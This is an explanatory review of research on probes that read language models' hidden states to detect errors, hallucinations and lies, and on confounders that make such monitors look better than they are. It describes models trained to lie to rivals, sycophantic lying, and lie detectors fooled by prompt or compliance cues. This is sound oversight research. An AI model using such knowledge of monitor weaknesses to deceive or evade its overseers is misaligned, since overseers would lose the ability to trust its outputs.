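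| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as in the hospitals it was trained on. Widening the gap between the rates in either direction raised the score on the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana scores fell, but their intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 with equal rates, 0.552 to 0.730 in the top row), so it is unclear from this experiment whether a wider gap makes a network worse at a new hospital.

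A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Data from a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into inpatient and emergency images without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one of them stored its images with inverted colours.

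### COVID-19 and beer

Two years later, COVID-19 detectors showed a more extreme version of this problem. Many research groups had taken their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks in the same way, using 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and negative ones from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

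DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations for the loss. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a fixed network, did no better, so making an error probe linear offers no protection. The loss also persisted when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so differences in the labels were not the main cause.

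They also tested a suspected shortcut by swapping the left-right marker between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap moved the network's prediction towards the class that the new marker usually accompanied. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy, because it shows that the network used the marker.

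Networks trained on the Valencia data also scored well on held-out images and poorly elsewhere, even though the positives and negatives came from neighbouring hospitals in the same region. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers recommended that every institution contribute both positive and negative cases.

In a third study, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, which no X-ray could plausibly show. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The networks relied on traces of the clinic and the equipment. Removing one such cue mostly led them to use another, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*.

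### How pooling inflates AUROC

An error probe trained on several datasets at once can also learn to recognise the dataset instead of the error. Suppose a researcher pools 100 answers from dataset A, of which 10 are wrong, with 100 from dataset B, of which 50 are wrong. If the probe learns only to recognise the dataset, it gives every answer from A an error score of 0.1 and every answer from B a score of 0.5.

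The pool contains 60 wrong and 140 right answers, which makes 8,400 pairs of one wrong and one right answer:

- In 4,500 pairs (50 × 90), the wrong answer is from B and the right one from A, so the probe ranks them correctly.
- In 500 pairs (10 × 50), the wrong answer is from A and the right one from B, so it ranks them the wrong way round.
- In the other 3,400 pairs, both answers are from the same dataset. Their scores are tied, and AUROC counts a tie as half.

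The AUROC is therefore (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.74, although within either dataset the probe ranks nothing and scores 0.5. For any two datasets and a probe of this kind, the calculation reduces to

AUROC = ½ + ½ (s_wrong − s_right)

where s_wrong is the share of all wrong answers that come from the dataset with the higher error rate, and s_right is the same share for right answers. In the example they are 50/60 and 50/140. With the sizes of Zech and colleagues' test sets and their overall pneumonia rates, the formula gives 0.86, which agrees with the score they measured for ranking by hospital.

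Calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. The probe is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, since 10% of the answers it scores 0.1 are wrong, as are 50% of those it scores 0.5.

A probe can also combine a real signal with this shortcut. If it ranked answers within each dataset with an AUROC of 0.65 and still put all of B above all of A, its pooled AUROC would be 0.80. The simplest control is to compute AUROC separately for each dataset and average the results, so that answers are compared only with others from the same dataset.

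### Provenance shift

Researchers who work with hospital records have given this problem a formal definition. They began with the practice of pooling clinical notes from several institutions, and *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) calls the result "confounding by provenance". Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, define the shift that exposes it. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the source. For an error probe, X is the hidden state, Y is 1 if the answer is wrong, and Z is the dataset. The source influences both the input and the label, which they draw as X ← Z → Y. Provenance shift occurs when this structure stays the same but

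P_train(Y | Z) ≠ P_test(Y | Z)

so that the error rate within a source differs between training and use. Neither the overall error rate nor the mix of sources has to change.

Some features of the input depend on the source and say nothing more about the label, such as a hospital's marker or a dataset's question template. If X′ stands for these features, a prediction based on them is

P(Y | X′) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | X′)

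The factor P(Z = z | X′) is the probability that the input comes from source z. It can stay accurate after training, because a template that identifies dataset A will still identify it. The factor P(Y | Z = z) is the source's error rate in the training data, and that rate can go out of date.

In the example, the probe identifies the dataset with certainty, so for each answer it predicts the old error rate of that answer's dataset. If both datasets later have an error rate of 30%, the probe's pooled AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.5. If the two old error rates swap, it falls to 0.26. The overall error rate is 30% in all three cases. A dataset the probe has never seen falls outside the definition, but a probe that only tells A from B cannot rank the answers in it.

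Tan and colleagues measure the strength of the link as log α, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates. It is 0 when the rates are equal and 0.7 in the example. They trained text classifiers on pairs of sources whose rates differed by a factor of about four, then tested them on samples where the difference ranged from tenfold in the same direction to tenfold in the opposite direction. They scored each classifier by worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of source and label it handles worst.

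Accuracy fell almost linearly as log α moved away from its training value. In the three collections drawn from separate sources, log α accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy on the original mix did not predict which training runs would stay accurate as log α changed, so resampling a test set to vary log α is a useful stress test. It requires only each item's source and grade.

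In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers tested a classifier that, unlike these, was close to a probe. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, averaged the internal vectors that Llama-2 computes for a clinical note and fitted a logistic regression to detect signs of drug abuse. They compared it with a logistic regression based only on which words occurred in the note. When 20% of the notes were positive, average precision fell as the two hospitals' rates moved away from their training values, with a slope of 0.012 for Llama-2 and 0.016 for the word-based model. Both losses were moderate, and the language model's representation gave very little extra protection.

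### A hallucination benchmark with three tasks

The clearest case among language models involves RAGTruth, a benchmark of responses that models wrote from material supplied in the prompt. It mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising texts and turning structured data into prose. Human annotators marked responses containing hallucinations, meaning claims the material does not support. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that the annotators marked 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text responses, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

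A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else scored an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, the best published detector at the time, scored 0.732 in its main version. ReDeEP computes its score from how much the model attends to the supplied material and how strongly its later processing steps change the hidden state. The table compares the rule with three detectors that use the model's internals.

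| Detector | All tasks together | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type only | 0.712 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's method | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 |
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 |

The results imply that hallucinations made up 82%, 35% and 34% of the test examples in the three tasks. If the test set has equal numbers of each task, the pair-counting formula applied to these rates gives the rule's score of 0.712.

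All three detectors did worse on each task alone than on the mixture, and ReDeEP was below chance on data-to-text. The linear probe also scored higher on the mixture, but it still had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks, where knowing the task doesn't help. It had therefore found some signal related to hallucination, or at least to something that varies within a task. Judging the probe only by its mixture score of 0.795 would greatly overestimate that signal.

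The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a structured data format full of brackets and quotation marks. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise these prompts from Llama-2's hidden states, and it scored 1.0. This result matches that of the hospital-naming network of Zech and colleagues and has the same limitation. According to the knee study, a network's ability to learn a cue does not establish that it uses that cue for another task. The gap between the pooled scores and the scores within tasks is the stronger evidence for RAGTruth.

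The linear probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.514 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored 0.45 to 0.56. This second result is weaker evidence of failed transfer, because those probes were already close to chance on the task they were trained on. They scored only 0.56 to 0.60 there because the layer had been chosen to suit the whole mixture of tasks.

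Pooled training may also have contributed to a failure described earlier. The nine medical collections used by Jafar and colleagues have error rates from 6% to 72%, so a probe trained on all of them could reduce its training error by recognising which collection an example came from. Jafar and colleagues scored each test dataset separately, which keeps this shortcut from inflating their results, but a probe could still learn it instead of something more useful.

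### Wording, negation and length

A single dataset can give labels away through its wording. To measure how much, researchers train a surface baseline, a predictor that sees the text or some simple property of it but no hidden states. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls its score the floor and the best score attainable from the full input the ceiling. A probe can then be placed between them:

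share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg computed floors for several well-known probes, using short sequences of letters and words from the text. Marks and Tegmark's probes, for example, classify statements as true or false. On most of their datasets the floor was near chance, so wording could not explain the probes' success. On two datasets that compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than forty-two"), the floor reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, because a predictor can work out the answer from the number words. A near-perfect probe score on these two datasets is therefore almost no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the text.

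Transfer was a much better test. A wording-only predictor trained on the two number datasets was right 49% of the time on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%, closing 94% of the gap between the wording-only predictor and a perfect score. The wording patterns learned from the number datasets were useless on the translations, so something in the hidden states must have carried over.

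Another set of probes is meant to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's hidden states. They scored 0.94 to 0.98 on role-played conversations written to reveal these attributes, but the wording of the conversations alone was enough to score 0.92 to 0.98. Garg concludes that the scores don't show whether the model represents these attributes internally.

The same interpretation applies to the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which clearly beat a wording-only predictor on some other datasets but not on new trivia questions. In both studies, the baseline was most useful when the researchers transferred it along with the probe.

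A probe's score can also drop on new data because the ceiling falls. In a simulation where Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly, a shift in the data cut a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information about the target. The share recovered therefore hardly changed (78% before, 82% after). The ceiling is unknown for real language models, and Garg sets it to 1, which makes the share recovered a conservative estimate.

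Some confounders are simpler than wording, such as negation and answer length. Dubanowska and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe dropped to chance on negated sentences. The probe seems to have learned something like "true and contains no negation", which is the same as "true" in training data without negations. Dubanowska and colleagues also cite evidence that uncertainty scores vary with answer length. Training a predictor on length alone shows how much of a probe's accuracy length could explain.

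### Lie detectors that track compliance

Prompts and instructions can also be confounders. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. This target differs from error, but the probes have the same form and researchers train them the same way.

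On Llama 3.3 70B, six of the eight probes seemed to work at first, scoring roughly between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer had come from a prompt that described a helpful assistant, and every false one from a prompt that described a character, so a probe could get a perfect score by distinguishing the prompts. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt. The score of a probe based on asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and that of one trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The scores of two other probes barely changed.

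Von Klinski and colleagues then built test sets in which a suspected confounder favors the wrong answer. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, "(13)", while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows the formatting instruction. Seven of the eight probes scored below 0.4 on this test, and four of them scored 0.105 or less. The eighth scored 0.956, but it had ranked answers backwards in the original test.

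Every true answer in this set breaks the instruction and every false one follows it, so a probe that scores 0.032 for truth scores 0.968 for compliance. The probe may instead be detecting how likely an answer is, because the model would probably rarely give an answer in the wrong brackets. A separate test, in which the context makes false answers more likely than true ones, helps to decide between these explanations. One probe trained on plain facts scored 1.000 on that test but only 0.105 on the compliance test, so likelihood cannot explain its failure. Other probes were weak on both tests.

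Error probes can make a similar mistake by detecting refusals that the graders counted as wrong, as some of Kazei's probes may have done.

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on facts mixed with cases where the prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the tests for compliance, likelihood and the character's beliefs, which is unsurprising because they designed its training data to separate truth from such confounders. Its score of 0.976 with both kinds of answer under the character's prompt is better evidence, since no flat-earthers or medieval physicians appeared in training.

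### Labels that coincide perfectly

In the COVID-19 data and in some of these lie-detection data, the confounder and the label agree on every training example. Jayabahu (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and studies it in a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. A researcher who trains one probe to predict the truth and another to predict the prescribed answer, using only conversations with allies, gives both the same hidden states and the same labels and therefore gets the same probe twice. With a rival the two labels are opposites, so

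AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

This holds for any probe and any model, because it follows from the labels alone. The ally data cannot determine which of the two AUROCs will be high.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. After this training, a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 at reading the true bit when the model was talking to rivals. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same test, but the first probe's score shows that the model had not hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

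The outcome is not always an inversion. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Jayabahu also describes two limits of the experiment. The mixed training set was about twice as large, so without a comparison at equal size it is unclear how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of it rather than something the model worked out.

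Refitting a probe for each prompt can also make a model's representation of the truth appear to reverse when it has not. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the system prompt and fitted a new ally-only probe for each. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 with rivals. A single probe, fitted under a reference prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants. For the prompt with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly.

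### Matching the control to the confounder

Each of these confounders needs its own control.

| Possible confounder | Control | Result that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset or task | Score each dataset separately, and compare with a predictor that sees only the dataset's name | The pooled score is much higher than the separate ones |
| Wording or topic | Train a predictor on the text alone, and transfer it with the probe | It does as well as the probe |
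| Length | Train a predictor on the length alone | It does as well as the probe |
| Negation | Add negated versions of the test items | Accuracy falls to chance or below |
| Prompt | Put right and wrong answers under the same prompt | The score drops sharply |
| Compliance or likelihood | Build a test set where it points away from the correct answer | The score falls below 0.5 |

Hewitt and Liang proposed control labels in 2019 for probes that predict grammatical properties. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. A high score on these meaningless labels shows that the probe is flexible enough to memorise them, so its score on the real labels deserves less trust. The beer-drinking label in the knee study is a similar check for X-rays.

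A researcher with pooled error data can shuffle the grades within each dataset before training. This removes every link between a hidden state and its own grade but keeps each dataset's error rate. If a probe trained on the shuffled grades still scores well on the real ones, it is recognising the dataset. In the example with error rates of 10% and 50%, such a probe would score about 0.74.

If a surface baseline matches the probe's score, that score is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond surface features. The probe may still do so, since the two can succeed for different reasons. If the baseline fails to match the probe, that is only limited evidence that the probe detects more than surface features, because a stronger text model might have found a pattern that counts of words and letters miss.

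Controls can rule out only the confounders that researchers have thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confounder tests, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared the character's prompt. Some other factor caused the low score, and the researchers could not identify it.

Testing on an outside dataset catches unknown confounders only if they change there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside hospitals as well as in their own. Shortcuts based on such features could survive an external test, so they may explain part of the performance that remained in Valencia. Zech and colleagues mention a confounder that could be present almost everywhere. Patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube, and a network that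 detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung will miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Some spurious associations are in the language model itself. If two things often occur together in its training text, the model may wrongly infer one from the other. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varies the strength of such associations and tests detectors based on confidence, consistency and internal probes. The associations produce confident, consistent errors that standard detectors miss, and the problem persists in larger models. Balancing the probe's own training data would not remove these associations from the model.

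Recognition of the dataset also cannot explain every loss of accuracy. Zech and colleagues trained one network only on Mount Sinai images, so it could not learn to tell hospitals apart, but its AUROC still fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. The medical probes that Jafar and colleagues trained on single collections lost about half of their advantage over chance on the other collections. Hidden subgroups, like Mount Sinai's two departments, may account for part of these losses. Another possible explanation for language models is that their hidden states mark errors differently when the model recalls a fact than when it reads a passage or does arithmetic. None of these controls can test that explanation.

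## Whether errors are encoded the same way across tasks

Even a probe that avoids every confounder can fail on a new task if the hidden states encode errors differently there. Some researchers think a single direction in the hidden states separates wrong answers from right ones in every task. Others think each skill has its own error signal, or that general and skill-specific directions both exist. An overseer should be able to find a single direction with varied training data, but would need graded examples of every kind of work the model does if the signals are separate.

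### A worked example with two tasks

A linear probe's weights define a direction, and its score rises as the hidden state moves in that direction. Suppose a hidden state had only two entries instead of thousands. In task A, wrong answers average 2 higher than right answers on the first entry and 1 higher on the second, a shift of (2, 1). In task B, the shift is (−1, 2). Within each group of answers, right or wrong, the two entries vary independently, each with a variance of 1.

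For a probe with weights w and a task with shift δ, the gap between the average scores of wrong and right answers, in standard deviations of the score, is

s = (w·δ) / |w|

where |w| is the length of w. If the scores follow a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random answers, and the difference between two scores has twice the variance of one. In this setting, the best probe for a task has weights proportional to the task's shift.

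| Probe weights | AUROC on task A | AUROC on task B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the best probe for A | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 2), the best probe for B | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| (1, 3), the sum of the two | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The probes for A and B are orthogonal (at right angles), and each is useless on the other task, yet the direction (1, 3) works well on both. Two tasks can therefore share a useful direction even when their probes are orthogonal.

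But the success of (1, 3) does not show that the two tasks share a signal either, because (1, 3) is only the sum of two unrelated probes. If errors in another task shifted some other entry of the hidden state, (1, 3) would score 0.50 there. Such a sum also gets weaker as tasks are added. If the shifts are equally long and all at right angles to each other, it scores 0.79 on each of four tasks and 0.69 on each of ten. A probe that works on every task it was trained on is therefore weak evidence of a general error signal, and a task left out of training is a much better test.

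### The case for one shared direction

A probe trained on one dataset learns whatever separates right from wrong answers there, which may be a general sign of error mixed with features specific to that dataset. Those features differ between datasets, so training on many datasets should remove them from what the probe learns and leave the general sign. On this view, poor transfer from a single dataset shows only that the training data were too narrow.

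*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) tests this idea with linear probes trained on a diverse collection of datasets. It compares the probes with two baselines, the model's output probabilities and the model's own judgement of the answer. On tasks absent from training, the probes were on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate than the better baseline. When the training data covered the test domain, the advantage was 6.7 points. Most of the advantage therefore remained on new tasks, which is hard to explain if every task has a wholly separate signal.

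*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* provides further support, using probes that read the hidden state at the line break after an answer. A probe trained on a sentence-comparison task predicted almost perfectly whether the model, Gemma 3 27B, would accept its own trivia answers. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a general mechanism for evaluating answers. However, the model accepted 68% of its wrong trivia answers, so a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would flag only 32% of the errors. Probes trained to predict whether a second attempt would succeed had nearly orthogonal directions in the two tasks. The tasks may share a signal for the model's verdict without sharing one for the error itself.

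### The case for separate signals

The view that error signals are specific to a skill goes back to Orgad and colleagues, who trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Their ten datasets covered trivia, mathematics, film reviews, common-sense reasoning and other tasks. Most transferred scores were above 0.5, but this does not by itself show partial transfer. Scores below 0.5 were flipped to the same distance above it, so even a probe with no signal would usually score slightly above 0.5.

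The comparison with a confidence baseline is more informative. The baseline was the lowest logit, or raw score, that the model gave to any token in its answer. In Mistral-7b-instruct, probes beat it on the datasets they were trained on, by 0.85 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and by 0.92 to 0.71 on mathematics. On other datasets, they rarely did better than the baseline.

Probes did transfer between tasks that require similar skills, both among three sets of factual questions and among three sets of common-sense reasoning questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has several mechanisms for solving problems and represents truth separately for each. This is a simple explanation for the failures, but they trained each probe on only one dataset. The results could also occur if the tasks share a direction that probes trained on a single dataset don't find.

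Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, addressed that objection by training probes on mixtures of datasets. They used seven datasets of factual questions, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, with answers from three open models. Whichever dataset they left out, a linear probe trained on the other six did much worse on it than one trained on that dataset. A more flexible probe, which combined 16 small neural networks with a component that chooses between them, did no better than the linear one.

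They then built a probe for the seventh task by combining the six other probes, this time using the seventh task's grades to choose the best weights. It still performed worse than the probe trained on the seventh task itself. This is the strongest evidence for separate signals, because neither narrow training data nor poorly chosen weights can explain the gap.

Their geometric evidence is weaker. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if orthogonal and −1 if opposite. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well between the two datasets, had one above 0.7. But a cosine below 0.5 can still be far higher than chance. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional hidden states would have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time, so 0.3 would be a sizeable overlap.

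Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared under 15% of the hidden-state entries they used. Here too, the low overlap may have another explanation. If many entries carry similar information, a sparse probe keeps a few of them more or less arbitrarily, so two probes can use different entries to detect the same signal.

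A probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and slightly worse than each task's own probe. The direction (1, 3) in the worked example behaves the same way. Azizian and colleagues regard this result as a sign of orthogonality, but the sum would also do well if the probes pointed in largely the same direction, so the result fits both views.

A more cautious threshold does not correct a probe direction that is wrong for the task. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers accepted as correct below 30% on tasks left out of training. With an ordinary threshold, the average share was 34%, and in a fifth of cases it was about 69% or more. A conservative method designed for several tasks cut the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 52% under the ordinary threshold.

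### The case for a spectrum

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has directions of every degree of generality, and that a probe trained on one dataset learns a blend of them. The paper argues that both camps draw the wrong conclusion from their evidence, because a general direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly between two datasets, and specific directions can exist even when transfer is good.

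One study tested truth and lie probes, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. Five datasets each contained true and false statements of one kind: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds or ethical judgements. Another dataset covered sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

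As the worked example shows, adding up unrelated signals could produce that last result, so the experiments that removed directions are more informative. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction correctly classified between 85% and 100% of the items, depending on the domain. They then removed these general directions, along with others that only some of the domains shared, and trained probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the rest.

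If truth had only one direction, removing that direction should have left nothing for a probe to detect. But a probe that works on only one dataset could also be relying on a shortcut specific to that dataset. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features.

They partly addressed this by adding the directions to the hidden states of a smaller Llama while it answered new factual questions. Most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, so they are probably not all artefacts. The general direction slightly reduced it. This matters little to an overseer because a direction can predict errors even if the model doesn't use it to produce answers.

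How well a probe generalizes also depends on how developers trained the model. Probes trained on statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, before the training that turns them into assistants, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. Kazei found that probes for errors in a model's own answers kept most of their margin on new datasets in a Llama model but not in Gemma or Qwen. Whether errors are encoded the same way across tasks may therefore depend on the model.

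*The Confidence Manifold* gives more evidence that joint training can recover a shared direction, this time with the test datasets left out of training. Its probes were tested on right and wrong answers to questions about science, common sense and factual claims. The table gives average AUROC over three such datasets, first for a probe trained only on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, then for one trained on several datasets excluding the test dataset.

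| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Two smaller GPT-2 models gained as little as GPT-2 Large. All the GPT-2 models were smaller than the others and had no assistant training, so the study doesn't show whether their size or their lack of assistant training limits the gain.

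These gains are hard to reconcile with the failures that Azizian and colleagues found using the same kind of test. Differences between the tasks may explain the discrepancy. *The Confidence Manifold* used short, ready-made answers, and its training mixture may have included a dataset similar to the test dataset. The average also leaves out HaluEval, where transfer from TruthfulQA was worst. Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers and held out tasks as different as word problems and biology. In Jafar and colleagues' medical and reading experiments, probes trained on all the datasets in one family likewise performed at chance on the other.

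The part of the signal that transfers may also span more than one direction. Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's hidden states to the directions that varied most on TriviaQA, then retrained their neural-network probes. With 64 of the 2,304 dimensions, the probe kept 85% of its lead over chance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 dimensions, it kept 72% on TriviaQA and 75% on HaluEval, and its PopQA score was indistinguishable from chance. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that two to eight dimensions are enough on TruthfulQA. A count based on one dataset can therefore miss directions that matter on another, although the two studies chose their dimensions by different methods.

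Bhandari and colleagues also found that neural network probes transferred better than linear probes in five of six tests, and inferred that a single direction misses part of the signal. But the way they labeled the data may also explain the result. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes to predict whether that word was correct, which depends on both the word and whether the answer was right. A neural network can combine the two itself, but a linear probe can't unless the language model has already combined them. Bhandari and colleagues don't settle whether this explains the networks' advantage.

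### Why some scores fall below chance

A transferred probe scores below 0.5 when errors in the new task shift the hidden state against the probe's direction. Suppose errors in task C cause a shift of (−2, 1), so the first entry moves the opposite way from task A and the second moves the same way. The best probe for A scores 0.17 on C, but a probe that uses only the second entry scores 0.76 on both tasks. A strongly reversed score therefore doesn't rule out a direction that works for both. Two tasks like these lack such a direction only if their errors cause exactly opposite shifts.

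This could explain why the TruthfulQA probes scored below chance on HaluEval. Because TruthfulQA's wrong answers are popular misconceptions, a probe may learn that familiar-sounding answers are wrong. On a dataset where the correct answers sound more familiar, that rule would rank the answers backwards. No experiment has tested this explanation. *The Confidence Manifold* instead cites the fact that the two datasets' probes are nearly orthogonal (absolute cosine 0.08). But in the worked example, orthogonal probes score 0.50 on each other's tasks, so orthogonality alone can't explain scores below chance.

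Labels can also cause a reversal. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as a lie because it violates the request. A probe trained on this dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Because the dataset's labels are the opposite of literal truth, a low score would be expected if the probe had learned to detect truth and label it as lying.

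The same labels raise a doubt about the general direction. A probe that tracked only literal truth could not do well on both the ordinary and the dishonest statements. The jointly trained probe did well on both, so it must also respond to whether a statement fits the request. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to catch false answers, because a false answer can be what the prompt asked for.

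An overseer can correct a reversed probe by flipping its sign, but needs graded answers from the new task to tell that the probe is reversed.

### Why transfer can work in only one direction

If errors in task D shift the hidden state by (1, 0) and errors in task E shift it by (1, 3), the tasks share the signal in the first entry, and E has a stronger signal of its own in the second. The best probe for D uses only the first entry and scores 0.76 on both tasks. The best probe for E puts most of its weight on the second entry, which is useless for D, so it scores 0.99 on E but 0.59 on D. Probes therefore transfer better from a task with a weak, general signal to one with a strong, specific signal than in the other direction.

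The MNLI and TriviaQA probes that predict a model's verdict on its own answers show this pattern. The TriviaQA probe transferred badly, although the signal was stronger in TriviaQA. But the difference in signal strength explains only part of the asymmetry. If the hidden states varied equally in every direction in both tasks, as in the worked example, the two probes' other scores would imply a score of 0.78 for transfer from TriviaQA to MNLI, but the measured score was 0.587. One possible cause of the remaining loss is that the TriviaQA probe relies on hidden-state entries that are steady in trivia questions but vary for unrelated reasons in MNLI.

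Orgad and colleagues also found one-way transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics and could not explain it.

### Measuring similarity relative to the data

The ordinary cosine treats every entry of the hidden state as equally important. But hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a weight on an entry that never changes doesn't affect the ranking of answers.

Two probes can rank answers almost identically even when their weights point in nearly opposite directions. For example, the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92. If the first entry of the activation vector has a standard deviation of 1, the second has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, then the large weights on the second entry hardly affect the scores, and the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.995.

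A better measure weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the new task's hidden states, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together:

similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the new data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the similarity between a transferred probe and the new dataset's own probe accounted for 98% of the variation in transferred AUROC, while the ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. The hidden states had 8,192 entries, but the data varied in effectively fewer than 100 dimensions.

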